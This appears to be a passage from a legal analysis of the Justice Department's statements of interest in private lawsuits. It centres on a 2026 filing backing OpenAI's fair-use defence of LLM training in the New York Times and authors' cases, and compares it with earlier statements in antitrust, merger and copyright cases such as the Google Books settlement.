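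The department has also repeatedly filed statements of interest in suits over pricing algorithms, in which plaintiffs accuse competitors of using shared software to coordinate prices or payments. It filed them in the RealPage litigation over apartment rents in November 2023, in suits involving the property software company Yardi and the casino operator Caesars in March 2024, and in the MultiPlan litigation over health insurers' payments in March 2025. The MultiPlan filing came two months into Trump's second term, so the practice continued after the change in administration.

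Two other recent statements have drawn attention because of who benefits. In one, from July 2025, the department supported an antitrust claim by Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, against the Washington Post and other news organizations.

The second came on September 15, 2026, two weeks after the OpenAI filing. Twelve states, including California, had sued to stop the media company Paramount Skydance from buying Warner Bros. Discovery. The Department of Justice had already closed its investigation, concluding that the merger was unlikely to harm competition or consumers. Paramount then asked the judge to make the states post a $1.88 billion bond, from which it could recover its losses if it won. According to Insurance Journal's *Paramount Seeks $1.9 Billion Bond From States in Merger Lawsuit* (2026), the company based the figure on its financing costs and "ticking fees", extra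 payments it would owe if the deal did not close before October 1. In July, the judge had declined to order a bond.

California replied that Paramount had brought the cost of delay on itself and should not shift it to the public and a nonprofit union (Chmielewski, 2026, *California, Writers Guild ask court to reject Paramount request*). The department sided with Paramount, arguing that states or private parties who obtain an injunction against a merger must post a "proper bond" (Lindsay, 2026, *Trump's DOJ Says States Should Pay Paramount's $1.88 Billion Bond*). The states had read the law as requiring a bond only if a court found that the injunction was "improvidently granted". No ruling on the bond had been reported when the case ended in a settlement, which a federal judge approved (ABC News, 2026, *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout*).

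The department's reading of the statute would have made it much riskier for states to challenge a merger that federal officials had cleared. The department was using a statement of interest to limit what other governments could do, a very different use from protecting federal property.

Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, group the OpenAI, Paramount and Children's Health Defense statements together and write that the administration has a history of supporting AI firms, media allies and parties who target certain news outlets. All three statements fit that description, but they are a selection from a longer record. Most of the 21 entries on the Antitrust Division's list have nothing to do with media or AI, including suits about turkey, sugar, frozen potatoes and college sports. Testing the charge properly would also require a list of the requests the department turned down, which nobody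 outside the government has.

Fischer and Flynn also report that no career antitrust attorneys signed the OpenAI filing, though they sign many statements of interest. Their absence is weaker evidence than it seems because the case is about copyright.

### Objections to the practice, and the replies

#### Secrecy

Zapana supports statements of interest in civil rights cases but objects to how little the public knows about them. The department does not explain how it picks cases, and it has published statements unevenly across its website. The New York Times reported in 2015 that civil rights groups had "flooded" the department with requests for help, but readers could not find out which groups had asked or which had succeeded. Zapana predicted that corporations and wealthy individuals might start asking for help too.

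Several of Zapana's proposed remedies would take little effort. The department could put every statement in one searchable place, give early notice that it may file, and propose a schedule for the parties' responses. It could also disclose which private groups had contacted it about a case. Such disclosure would have been useful in the OpenAI litigation, where the Chamber of Progress lobbied publicly but others may have lobbied privately.

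There is no sign that the department consulted widely inside the government either. Fischer and Flynn's sources said the filing surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. Something similar happened in 2019, when the department filed a statement about the remedy in the FTC's own antitrust suit against the chipmaker Qualcomm. The FTC told the judge that it had neither taken part in the filing nor asked for it.

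Bartholomew doubts that written guidelines would help, because the department could rewrite them at any time. Bartholomew wants Congress to amend Section 517 to say which interests do not count, starting with opinions on court procedure and on the meaning of the antitrust laws. A similar rule for copyright would exclude most of the September 2026 filing, which mainly argues about the meaning of fair use. But Bartholomew's amendment would also have excluded the department's statement in the Amazon case, even though Bartholomew agrees with the department that strict pleading standards hinder antitrust enforcement.

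#### Politics

Private parties filed at least 14.6 million civil suits in American courts in 2013, by Zapana's count, and the department could have claimed an interest in the law at issue in many of them. Its choice of cases therefore matters as much as its arguments, and some choices are hard to explain. In 2005 it defended the New York Police Department's random bag searches on public transportation, and it later defended New Jersey's plan to close two homes for people with developmental disabilities. Zapana could not see why a city or state with its own lawyers needed this help, and the same question could be asked about OpenAI and Microsoft.

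The department's positions also change when a new president takes office. Under Obama it took a hard line on no-poach agreements, in which employers promise not to hire each other's workers. In 2019, under Trump, it filed several statements asking judges to treat such agreements more leniently when they are between a franchise chain and its franchisees. Under Biden it told a court that those statements did not "fully and accurately reflect" the government's current views. Bartholomew uses this episode to show how one round of statements creates work for the next administration. The episode also suggests that the department's position on AI training could last only as long as the administration that adopted it. If Stein's ruling is appealed, a later administration could take a different position in the appeals court.

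One reply is that elections are the proper check on choices like these. Zapana agrees, as long as voters know what the department is doing, and compares the president to a governor whose state prosecutors make unpopular decisions. Voters often don't know what the department is doing in an obscure suit in a distant county, though they are more likely to know in a case brought by the New York Times.

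#### The judge's role

Bartholomew objects on constitutional grounds that interpreting statutes is a job for judges, and that a stream of executive branch opinions encourages them to leave that job to the executive. The article quotes Justice William Douglas's 1972 warning that a court could become "a mere errand boy for the Executive Branch". On this view, Section 517 lets the department attend to the government's interests but not instruct courts on what the law means.

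This argument would also condemn every amicus brief on a legal question, since anyone who files one is telling a judge how to read the law. The Solicitor General regularly files such briefs in the Supreme Court. A judge who reads a statement and still decides independently gives up no authority. The danger lies in how much a judge defers to the statement, and Bartholomew's more practical complaint is that judges seldom explain how much a statement influenced them.

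A narrower objection is that when a government lawyer argues about the facts from outside the case, those claims aren't tested by evidence and cross-examination as the parties' claims are. Zapana thinks judges should welcome the department's resources in civil rights cases, where plaintiffs are often poor, but recommends that the department generally limit itself to legal arguments. In some statements, the department has expressly declined to take a position on the facts.

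Defenders of the practice also point to the department's expertise. It has more than a century of experience with antitrust law, for example, while a judge may never have handled an antitrust case. Judges seem to value the help. Zapana cites a 2008 survey in which 86.4% of 227 federal trial judges called government amicus briefs moderately or very helpful, though the survey does not separate fields of law. The expertise argument is stronger for a statement about disability regulations the department wrote than for one about copyright, because the government's copyright specialists work in another office and had reached a different view on market dilution.

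#### Cost and delay

A statement costs the department much less than bringing a case, so some antitrust experts praise it as an efficient tool for an agency short of staff. Bartholomew answers that they overlook the costs to everyone else. In *Steves & Sons v. JELD-WEN*, for example, a door manufacturer won a jury verdict against a competitor over a merger and asked the judge to order the competitor to sell off part of its business. The department filed a statement about that remedy in June 2018, and both sides claimed that the statement supported them. The judge appointed a special master to evaluate the department's recommendations, the parties filed more briefs, and the judge eventually ordered the sale.

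*Steves* is an extreme case that shows a risk more than a typical result. Whether a statement causes such trouble depends a lot on its timing and clarity, and the OpenAI filing caused no comparable trouble. Bartholomew also complains that many statements duplicate the parties' own arguments, a criticism that fits the OpenAI filing better.

Filing a public statement also lets the other side read the government's argument and respond to it, which it cannot do when officials talk privately with a company. If the department instead waits for an appeal, it may never get to speak, because many cases settle first. Sacramento County settled the mental health case less than two years after the department filed its statement, and *Bartz*, a copyright case, also settled.

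## What the September 2026 filing argues

The department's lawyers asked Judge Stein to accept two legal propositions: that training an LLM puts copied text to a new purpose, and that an LLM's ability to compete with writers is not a harm that copyright law recognizes. They spent about four of their 19 pages on why the government cares and about ten on these two propositions. The rest covers how LLMs work and the basics of fair use.

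### The interests behind the brief

The Department of Justice began with industrial policy, citing two executive orders. In the first, dated January 23, 2025, President Trump committed the government to America's "global AI dominance". The second, dated June 2, 2026, was about encouraging AI innovation and speeding up its adoption. The department claimed an interest in the outcome because a ruling against AI training could slow the industry.

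The department next quoted a 2022 warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that national security could suffer if the country fails to adopt AI. The examples were military, such as analyzing intelligence, improving drones and recommending targets. The warning concerns the adoption of AI, not the text used to train it. The department connected the two by arguing that rules that make it much harder to build an AI industry in America help adversaries who don't have such rules. It did not estimate how much harder a licensing requirement would make building that industry.

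The department's third interest is in the correct reading of the Copyright Act and the constitutional clause that authorizes it. On this point, the department quoted the President's National Policy Framework of March 2026, a set of recommendations to Congress. The framework favors protecting creators from infringing AI outputs but treats training itself as lawful. The framework is the administration's own opinion, so quoting it shows what the government wants but adds nothing to the legal argument.

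The last interest is competition in two markets. Among AI developers, the department feared that only the largest companies could afford license fees, which would leave them with an oligopoly. Among publishers, it expected most of the fees to go to established outlets with big archives, and called these payments "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". It argued that LLMs would help small publishers catch up and could direct readers to dissenting sources.

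The argument is slightly odd coming in support of OpenAI, which could afford license fees better than almost anyone. The smaller rivals that the argument would protect are not parties to the case before Stein. The department's example of a writer with little money using AI to illustrate an article is also awkward, because the job might otherwise require a photographer or a license. The writer gains, but the photographer loses a sale to AI, which is roughly the harm the plaintiffs allege.

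### One stage out of three

The Department of Justice divided LLM development into acquisition, training and output, following Stein's own April 2025 opinion, and addressed only training. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* pointed out that this leaves open how OpenAI acquired and stored its data.

The main authority for treating the stages separately is *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and the Andy Warhol Foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court considered only that license and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol could lawfully make the portrait. It explained that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a court has to look at the specific use the plaintiff is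 challenging.

The department found the same idea in older cases. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programs for private viewing, but it warned that reselling the recordings might be different. Ten years later it wrote that a parody used in an advertisement would get less indulgence than one sold for its own sake.

The department relied on *Authors Guild v. Google* to argue for analyzing each use in a lawsuit separately. In that case, the Second Circuit separately considered Google's search function, the snippets it displayed, and the digital copies that participating libraries could download, and approved all three. The department wants Stein to separate training from output in the same way, so that his view of ChatGPT's answers does not affect his ruling on training.

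### Why the department calls training transformative

A news article exists to inform or entertain readers. The Department of Justice argued that OpenAI copies articles for a different purpose, which is to teach a model statistical patterns in vocabulary, syntax and knowledge. The trained model can then edit emails, translate text, or write a skit. The department quoted both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* on this point.

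The department also compared training to the copying in *Google v. Oracle*. In that 2021 case, the Supreme Court let Google copy part of the Java programming interface for its Android phones because the copying let programmers apply their existing skills to a new platform. The department reasoned that copying text to train a model serves creativity in the same way.

The department argued that OpenAI's profits should not matter much because people usually do news reporting, criticism and other favored uses for profit too. It addressed the second and third fair use factors, the nature of the copyrighted work and the amount used, in a footnote. Although OpenAI copied whole works, the department argued that what matters is how much protected text reaches the public, and that none does through training alone.

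In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026), Matthew Sag, who has written about this kind of copying since 2009, calls the argument "hardly radical". He says it is basically the one that prevailed in cases about search engines, plagiarism detection and reverse engineering. In each case, a machine had to copy expression to do something else and did not ordinarily pass that expression on to the public.

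The comparison with *Google v. Oracle* is weaker because that case was about computer code. When the Delaware judge ruled against Ross Intelligence in 2025, he declined to apply a line of software cases to written text, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. But the department does not need *Oracle*, since *Authors Guild v. Google* involved entire books.

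The department's use of *Warhol* leaves a more serious gap. The department cited the case to distinguish one use from another, but the Supreme Court also wrote there that a copier needs a justification for the copying, particularly when the new product might substitute for the old one. The Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) relies on this requirement. It says that OpenAI and Microsoft acknowledge they could have built a working LLM without *A Game of Thrones*, and that nothing therefore justified copying it.

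They also cite Stein's own 2001 decision in *Byrne v. British Broadcasting Corporation*. The BBC had used a copyrighted song in a broadcast about Irish politics. Stein wrote that even if this was news reporting, the existence of "equally informative non-infringing alternatives" would prevent the BBC from winning on factor one.

A developer can answer that no single book is ever necessary to a collection of billions of texts. If courts applied the test book by book, it would rule out almost any use that depends on bulk copying. The authors accept, for the purposes of their motion, that OpenAI reasonably needed huge volumes of data, but they deny that the data had to include their books. The department did not discuss justification, so it gives Stein no help on a question he will probably have to answer.

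### Which market harms count

On factor four, the Department of Justice first argued that competition alone is not enough to show market harm. It quoted *Authors Guild v. Google* for the rule that the relevant harm is "significant substitutive competition", and that some lost sales do not defeat fair use. Copyright protects an author's expression, so a substitute has to give the public a significant amount of that expression.

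Two separate reasons for rejecting market dilution follow, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World helpfully listed one after the other:

1. Outputs are a different use from training, so the harm they cause is irrelevant to whether training is fair.
2. Even if outputs are relevant, those that merely belong to the same genre as the plaintiffs' works are not substitutes for them, because nobody owns a genre.

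The second reason is more valuable to OpenAI because Stein could accept it even if he rejected the first. To support it, the department cited an appeals court's 2012 remark that no poet can claim copyright in the form of a sonnet or limerick, and a 2026 article by the law professor Edward Lee.

The department called Judge Chhabria's reasoning in *Kadrey* "deeply flawed". It said he had merged training and output into one continuous use and then treated any book in the same category as a substitute. It also pointed out that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had hardly argued this theory and that Chhabria appeared to admit no earlier case had been decided on it.

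The department used Joan Didion as an example of where Chhabria's logic might lead. As a teenager, Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and she later called him her greatest influence. Her own books competed with those of other authors. The department argued that if training and output are one use, Didion should have been liable to Hemingway every time she published.

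The example somewhat misrepresents *Kadrey*. Chhabria was worried about a machine that can quickly produce countless competing works. One more novelist does not flood the market, so Didion would have had a good defense under his theory too. The copying at issue would also have been her typing, not her later books. The Authors Guild raises a similar objection to *Bartz*, arguing that LLMs can generate unlimited text at little cost and "are not children learning how to read and write".

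The best reply is that a large loss is not necessarily one that copyright law protects against. If a thousand novelists studied Hemingway and took most of his readers without copying his prose, he would have no copyright claim against their books. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and the Chamber of Progress argued similarly in another California AI case, *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, writing that copyright restrains infringement, not creative competition.

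But the department's legal argument for this conclusion has a gap. It called substantial similarity perhaps the most basic element of infringement and complained that Chhabria had overlooked it. The copies OpenAI trained on are the same as the originals, so their similarity is not in doubt. The department needs a rule that market harm counts under factor four only if it comes from *outputs* that are similar. The statute contains no such rule and requires courts to consider the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value, wording that the authors emphasize. The Second Circuit's language about substitution helps the department more than the statute does, though the court was writing about snippets from books, not about machines that write new books.

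In Senate testimony, Lee (2025) disagreed with Chhabria about dilution, as the department does, but also complained that both California judges had gone beyond what their cases required. Lee quoted the Supreme Court's caution in *Google v. Oracle* against answering more than necessary when technology is changing fast. The department asked Stein to reject "any argument" that training infringes, which is hard to reconcile with that advice.

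The filing's complaint about the lack of briefing on dilution in *Kadrey* is also less useful in this case, because Stein will have the briefing and evidence that Chhabria lacked. The Authors Guild devotes several pages to dilution and supports its argument with evidence, though the public version of the brief blacks out the key figures, including the share of new books that AI wrote.

### Public benefits

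In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court allowed judges applying factor four to compare the public benefits of copying with the copyright owner's likely losses. The Department of Justice used this to argue, as a fallback, that even if competition from AI counts as harm, the benefits of training "far outweigh" it.

The filing gave examples of people who use LLMs to write stories, songs and film scripts, and of officials who use them to analyze facts for national security. It mentioned Andy Masley, an independent writer and former physics teacher who used an LLM in writing a contrarian piece on how much water data centers use. According to the filing, authors at the Times itself also use LLMs to "conceptualize and edit" articles. Its source for this was a Futurism story with a headline about the Times issuing a "stern warning" to freelancers about using AI.

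Examples like these show that LLMs are useful, which nobody in the case seriously disputes. But the department didn't quantify the benefits or the losses, so the examples don't show that the benefits are greater. The comparison also has to be with a world in which developers pay for text or use less of it, not a world without LLMs.

The Authors Guild relies on a more recent Second Circuit decision that the department did not cite. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the court rejected a fair use defense for lending scanned books online without permission. It thought the long-term damage if writers lost their incentive to write would outweigh the short-term benefits to readers. The case is not a close match, because the Internet Archive gave people whole books and ChatGPT does not. Still, it binds Stein, and it shows that the Second Circuit takes the public's interest in future books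 as seriously as the public's interest in cheap access.

### What the department left open

The brief asks for a broad ruling but makes several concessions. The Department of Justice accepted that an output may not be transformative if it reconstructs and distributes a protected work. It wrote that fair use depends on each case's specific facts and uses, and it quoted the Supreme Court's warning against bright-line rules. A few pages earlier, it had endorsed the position that training in and of itself does not violate copyright law. These statements are compatible only if training is so similar across models that the facts rarely matter.

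The Statement of Interest took no position on whether licensing would be "financially or logistically feasible." It disclaimed any argument that the government had authorized OpenAI's copying under Section 1498. It also suggested that if the technology really calls for rewriting copyright principles, Congress should do it.

Another footnote addressed remedies in case OpenAI loses on some outputs. The department argued that any forward-looking remedy must go no further than giving the plaintiffs complete relief, citing *Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 Supreme Court decision that restricted injunctions protecting people outside a lawsuit. It added that a "tiny sliver of anomalous reconstructive outputs" could not justify cutting off LLM outputs in general or threatening massive liability for them, let alone for training.

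*CASA* supports only part of this. It concerns injunctions, while the massive liability would come mostly from damages, which the Copyright Act provides for separately. Complete relief could also be very broad if Stein certifies the authors' proposed class. The department cited no count of reproduced outputs to support the phrase "tiny sliver", only an OpenAI slide about the company's efforts to prevent them. OpenAI's low count of verbatim reproductions, which PPC Land reported, followed three days later. It fits the department's description, but it comes from one side's analysis.

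### Judging training apart from outputs

Even people who agree with the department's conclusion have criticized its strict separation of training from output. Sag accepts that training and output are legally distinct acts but finds the department's version "a little bit too categorical". Suppose a developer trained a model only on the Harry Potter novels, and the model reliably produced new stories with J.K. Rowling's protected characters, plots and settings. Sag thinks it would be very artificial to claim that those stories reveal nothing about the copying that made them possible.

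On October 29, 2026, Sag filed an amicus brief with Stein in support of neither party. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that training was highly transformative, but that judges should measure this by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. Sag, a scholar who broadly agrees with the department, would therefore have Stein consider evidence that the department calls irrelevant.

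The department does not itself keep training separate from outputs. It uses outputs such as edited emails and translations to show that training is transformative, and all the public benefits it cites come from what people do with a finished model. It is hard to see why harmful outputs should not count if useful ones do. *Authors Guild v. Google* does not support that distinction, because the court judged Google's scanning by what it allowed users to do and see, including whether the snippets could replace the books.

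The authors go further and argue that the purpose of OpenAI's training was to compete with them. According to the Authors Guild, OpenAI employees described their models as "very very good at writing stories" and predicted "economic disruption", and the company's head of writing quality repeatedly said that the models should substitute for authors. Much of this evidence is redacted. If it holds up, even *Kadrey* helps the authors on factor one, because Chhabria wrote in a footnote that the factor would favor the copyright owner if a developer designed its LLM to create competing works, even ones not substantially similar to the originals. The department quoted *Kadrey* on how transformative training is but did not mention that qualification.

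On September 29, four weeks after the department filed its brief, the Third Circuit supported the authors' approach by affirming the ruling against Ross Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called it the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had hired a contractor to write roughly 25,000 memos that matched legal questions with passages from court opinions. The contractor wrote the questions using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. Ross then trained its search tool on the memos.

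Ross's tool showed users only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and not Westlaw's headnotes. Under the department's theory, this should count strongly in Ross's favor, because the training revealed nothing to the public and the outputs copied nothing protected. But in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, judged the training by the product Ross built with it and held that the use was not fair, because Ross had used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose and had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

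Ross alerted the Third Circuit to the department's brief while the appeal was pending. Thomson Reuters replied that the brief did not support Ross's defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Four copyright scholars, Eric Priest, Zvi Rosen, Mark Schultz and Bhamati Viswanathan, had backed Thomson Reuters. They said that fair use is decided case by case with a focus on substitution, and that Ross had the burden of justifying its copying, according to LawNext's *Film Studios, News Media and Even Competitor LexisNexis* (2025).

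OpenAI has a good reply to *Ross*. The tool in that case was not generative AI and did only what Westlaw does, while ChatGPT does thousands of things that have nothing to do with novels or newspapers. Third Circuit decisions also do not bind Stein. If he judges training by what ChatGPT ordinarily produces, as Sag suggests, OpenAI's low count of verbatim outputs becomes helpful evidence. The department could therefore have given up its categorical rule without much weakening its argument against the claim that ChatGPT repeats articles. Its argument would have been weakened more against the authors, who claim that the models were meant to write competing books.

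### Books from pirate sites

The Department of Justice did not mention Library Genesis or any other pirate site in its brief, though it told Stein that its arguments apply to the book authors as well as the Times. The Copyright Office, by contrast, had treated the source of training data as central. According to Lowenstein Sandler, the Office warned that fair use is unlikely to cover copying from pirate sources to generate unrestricted, competing content, especially where licenses are reasonably available.

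The department's method helps the plaintiffs on the subject the filing omits. The Authors Guild argues that if *Warhol* requires a separate analysis of each use, then downloading a pirated book is its own use, and OpenAI cannot excuse it by pointing to the later training. The Guild cites Judge Alsup, who wrote in *Bartz* that such piracy would infringe even if a developer used the copy for training immediately and then discarded it.

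They also cite *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 Second Circuit decision about a company that photocopied journal articles for its scientists. The court held that the company's research purpose did not by itself excuse the copying. The decision gives the authors a binding precedent as well as a persuasive one from California.

The best reply is that downloading and training are one use. Sag argues that courts should weigh taking material from "unsavory sources" under factor four, not treat it as a distinct use. Lee has also rejected Alsup's view of pirated books. The authors acknowledge that Chhabria found in *Kadrey* that Meta had downloaded books solely for training, but they distinguish the case by saying that OpenAI also used its copies for other purposes.

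OpenAI makes the one-use argument in its own brief. To accept it, Stein would have to judge the download by the training it made possible, but the department has told him that the stages present distinct questions. Separating the stages protects OpenAI from evidence about its outputs but weakens its defense of how it got the books.

### Licensing

Under *Texaco*, a copyright owner's lost licensing fees count as market harm if the licensing market is traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The Authors Guild says such a market already exists for AI training, with more than 120 publicly disclosed deals and well over $1 billion in payments across the industry. The Copyright Clearance Center, whose photocopying licenses were important in *Texaco*, is one of the organizations offering AI training licenses.

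The Justice Department's discussion of factor four does not mention *Texaco* or lost licensing fees. The filing discusses licensing only as a policy problem, in the pages on the government's interests. There the department argues that only the largest developers might be able to pay for licenses. In a footnote, it takes no position on whether a licensing system could work, but says that a licensing requirement would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign ones. It also notes there that publishers already sell developers access to paywalled and real-time content.

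These statements don't quite contradict each other, because a licensing system can be workable but expensive, and publishers can sell access to new articles even if training on old ones is free. But they leave the department without a clear answer on market harm. If licensing is feasible, the authors can say they have lost real income. If it isn't, the department could have used that to answer *Texaco* but chose not to.

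The oligopoly argument also assumes that licensing would require every developer to pay fees that only the largest companies can afford. The President's policy framework encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing, though it did not decide when developers need a license. A collective system could charge small developers less. The department mentioned this part of the framework but never explained why an oligopoly would still arise under collective licensing.

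Sag thinks the department missed its strongest point, which is scale. Licensing sometimes works for millions of rights, as it does for the songwriters' society ASCAP, but Sag argues it cannot work for the billions involved in training a leading model. The amicus brief adds two legal points. According to Sag, copyright owners cannot control the market for transformative uses, and licenses that developers buy to get access or avoid a lawsuit do not prove a broader market exists.

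The first of these arguments is the best answer to the authors, because almost any fair use deprives an owner of a fee it would have liked to charge. If every such fee counted as harm, no one could win on factor four. But this argument works only if Stein has already found training transformative, so it cannot support factor one. The argument from scale is weaker against the authors than against the owners of ordinary web pages, because the authors accuse OpenAI of downloading millions of books, not billions, and Sag himself says licensing can sometimes work at that size.

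## How unusual the filing is for a copyright case

The September brief appears to be the government's first in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) and Lowenstein Sandler.

This claim is probably right. The suits are recent, their dockets are online, and reporters and lawyers follow them closely, so an earlier statement would be hard to miss. The government had taken part in AI cases that were not about training. Its January 2025 statement in *Musk v. Altman* was about antitrust law, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* the Copyright Office defended its refusal to register an image that the applicant said an AI system had made.

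The department filed at least four statements of interest in copyright cases between 2006 and 2010, three of them in the court where Judge Stein sits. The government had also argued to a trial judge before that copying was fair use, though the OpenAI filing may be the first to do so in some narrower sense.

### Two file-sharing cases

In the 2000s, record companies sued thousands of people for sharing music online. Several of the companies sued Tenise Barker in the Southern District of New York in August 2005. Their investigators had found a user of the file-sharing program Kazaa offering 611 music files to others, and they traced the account to Barker.

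The labels said Barker had infringed their right to distribute copies just by making songs available for others to download. Barker moved to dismiss, arguing that distribution requires an actual transfer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued more broadly in an amicus brief that the distribution right covers only material objects, so sending a file over the internet can never infringe it.

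On April 4, 2006, Rebecca Martin, a lawyer in a federal prosecutor's office, told the judge in a letter that the Justice Department might want to give its views on the scope of the distribution right. Barker's lawyer, Ray Beckerman, reported the letter on the blog Recording Industry vs People, in *US Department of Justice Says It May Want to File Papers* (2006). By April 21 the department had filed a statement of interest opposing EFF's argument, as Beckerman noted on the same blog in *Texas Dismissal Motion Fully Briefed in Arista v. Greubel* (2006).

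The department filed another statement on May 16, in a suit by record companies against Larry Alvarez in Abilene, Texas. Alvarez had also moved to dismiss, and the department opposed his motion. In Fonovisa's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Response to the Amicus Curiae Brief* (2006), the companies cited the government's brief to argue that sending a music file from one computer to another is distribution. They added that an EFF lawyer had written the same thing in 2003.

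It is less clear whether the government also supported the labels' broader theory about making files available. EFF wrote that the department had filed in support of the recording industry in Barker's case, which could be true whether or not the department endorsed that theory. Beckerman described the statement only as a response to EFF, and the record companies in Texas cited the government only on electronic transfers. The safer reading is that the department defended applying the distribution right to the internet.

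Both judges let the suits continue. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, Judge Sam Cummings listed the government's statement among the papers he had considered but did not discuss it. In *Fonovisa, Inc. v. Alvarez* (2006), he expressly declined to decide whether making works available violates the distribution right. He had an "incomplete understanding" of the technology and thought the question would be better resolved at summary judgment. Under the lenient test he applied, the companies only had to show a possible ground for liability, so their success is weak evidence that the government persuaded him.

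The US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled almost two years later, in *Elektra Entertainment Group, Inc. v. Barker* (2008). Judge Kenneth Karas declined to decide EFF's argument about material objects, which the government had helped to answer, because Barker had not raised it.

On making files available, Karas held that offering copies to a group of people for further distribution can infringe, but he rejected the "contourless" right the labels had proposed. Their complaint survived because it also alleged actual distribution, and he gave them 30 days to rewrite the rest. The labels had also relied on the views of Marybeth Peters, then Register of Copyrights. Those views did not persuade Karas, who cited a Second Circuit decision under which the Copyright Office's interpretations do not get controlling weight on undecided questions.

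These two statements disprove the claim that the September 2026 filing was the first in a copyright case. They differ from that filing in important ways, since the department was supporting copyright owners, at an early stage, on the meaning of a single right. Fair use was not at issue in Barker's motion, and Karas wrote in a footnote that it had no bearing on his ruling.

### The Google Books settlement

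The closest precedent for the OpenAI filing, at least in scale, is the pair of statements the department filed in *Authors Guild v. Google*. Those statements were about an attempt to settle the case. The fair use decision that the department relies on most in its brief to Stein came later in the same case.

The Authors Guild and several publishers sued Google over its book scanning in 2005. In October 2008 the parties proposed a class settlement under which Google would pay $125 million. The settlement would release Google from liability for past scanning and also let it sell access to the full text of millions of out-of-print books unless their owners objected. A new Book Rights Registry would represent copyright owners and could license Google to use the books in ways not yet specified.

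According to the letter that accompanied the department's brief (US Department of Justice, 2009), the Antitrust Division wrote to the judge, Denny Chin, unprompted, and on July 2, 2009 he ordered that the government could present its views by September 18. The division and the US Attorney's office in Manhattan filed the statement together on the last day allowed.

The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2009) praised the settlement's goals of letting people search millions of books for free and giving readers with disabilities access to texts they could not otherwise use. It nevertheless told Chin that the settlement did not meet the legal requirements for approval. It said that deciding the rights to millions of works at once is a policy change that normally belongs in legislation.

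Their main objection was based on Rule 23, the federal rule on class actions. A class settlement binds people who never appear in court, so the judge has to make sure that the named plaintiffs represent them fairly. The government saw little difficulty in settling the claims over scanning and short excerpts, because these concerned specific past conduct. It objected most strongly to giving Google open-ended rights to future uses, because it was hard to see how any author or publisher could bargain over such uses on behalf of every absent copyright owner.

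The department was especially worried about the owners of out-of-print books. Google needed permission to use in-print books for anything beyond scanning, but it could put out-of-print books into new products until an owner told it to stop. Many of these were orphan works, whose owners are difficult or impossible to find, and an heir who did not know about a copyright was unlikely to object to its use. Foreign copyright owners raised similar concerns, and the department doubted that the parties had given class members adequate notice.

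The department also objected on antitrust grounds. The settlement would have authors and publishers agree collectively on wholesale terms, and it might restrict price competition among retailers. It would also make Google the only company authorized to use a vast number of orphan works. The department called these concerns preliminary because its antitrust investigation was still open.

Some objectors wanted a rule that class settlements could never license future conduct. The department refused to endorse that rule, citing an appeals court decision that had approved a settlement granting rights across railroad land. It proposed changes to the Google settlement and asked Chin to encourage further talks, a position it repeated in *Justice Department Submits Views on Proposed Google Book Search Settlement*. By contrast, it now seeks a categorical ruling from Stein.

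The parties rewrote the settlement and removed most foreign books. The department filed again on February 4, 2010, acknowledging "substantial progress" but telling Chin that problems with class certification, copyright and antitrust remained, according to its *Justice Department Submits Views on Amended Google Book Search Settlement*.

Chin rejected the amended settlement in March 2011. Quoting the department's second statement, he wrote that the parties were using a class action to set up business arrangements that went far beyond their dispute. He also agreed that Congress should decide who looks after orphan works, and he worried that Google would gain a de facto monopoly over unclaimed books. These were the department's main arguments, but many of the about 500 submissions Chin had received, most of them opposed to the settlement, raised the same problems.

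The department helped defeat the settlement, which would have made a fair use ruling unnecessary. The parties then returned to litigating fair use, and Google won before Judge Chin in 2013 and before the Second Circuit in 2015.

The department's position before Stein in 2026 is in some tension with its position before Chin in 2009. In the earlier case it emphasized that copyright owners generally control whether and how others use their works, and it thought rights to millions of books were a matter for Congress. Now it wants a judge to hold that developers can train on such works without permission. The two positions are compatible, because Congress wrote the fair use exception into the statute, while the Google settlement would have bound absent owners by private agreement. But a ruling for OpenAI could affect as many copyright owners as the settlement would have, and the department's earlier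 caution about making policy in court would apply to that ruling too.

### Defending statutes and briefing appeals courts

Outside these few statements, the government has usually entered private copyright cases in other ways, such as to defend a statute's constitutionality. In April 2003, the department filed a brief in the federal trial court in Washington supporting the record industry's subpoena to make Verizon identify a customer accused of file sharing. The department presented the brief as a defense of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to beSpacific's *DOJ Backs Music Industry In Privacy Case*. The trial judge ruled against Verizon, but the D.C. Circuit reversed later that year, holding that the statute did not authorize the subpoena.

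The government became a party in *Capitol Records v. Thomas*, where a jury had ordered Jammie Thomas to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. Thomas argued that such an award was unconstitutional. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Capitol Records Inc. v. Thomas* (2007), Judge Michael Davis let the United States intervene to defend the statute. In the US government's memorandum, *Virgin Records America, Inc v. Thomas*, the department addressed only the constitutional question and took no position on whether Thomas had properly asked for a new trial.

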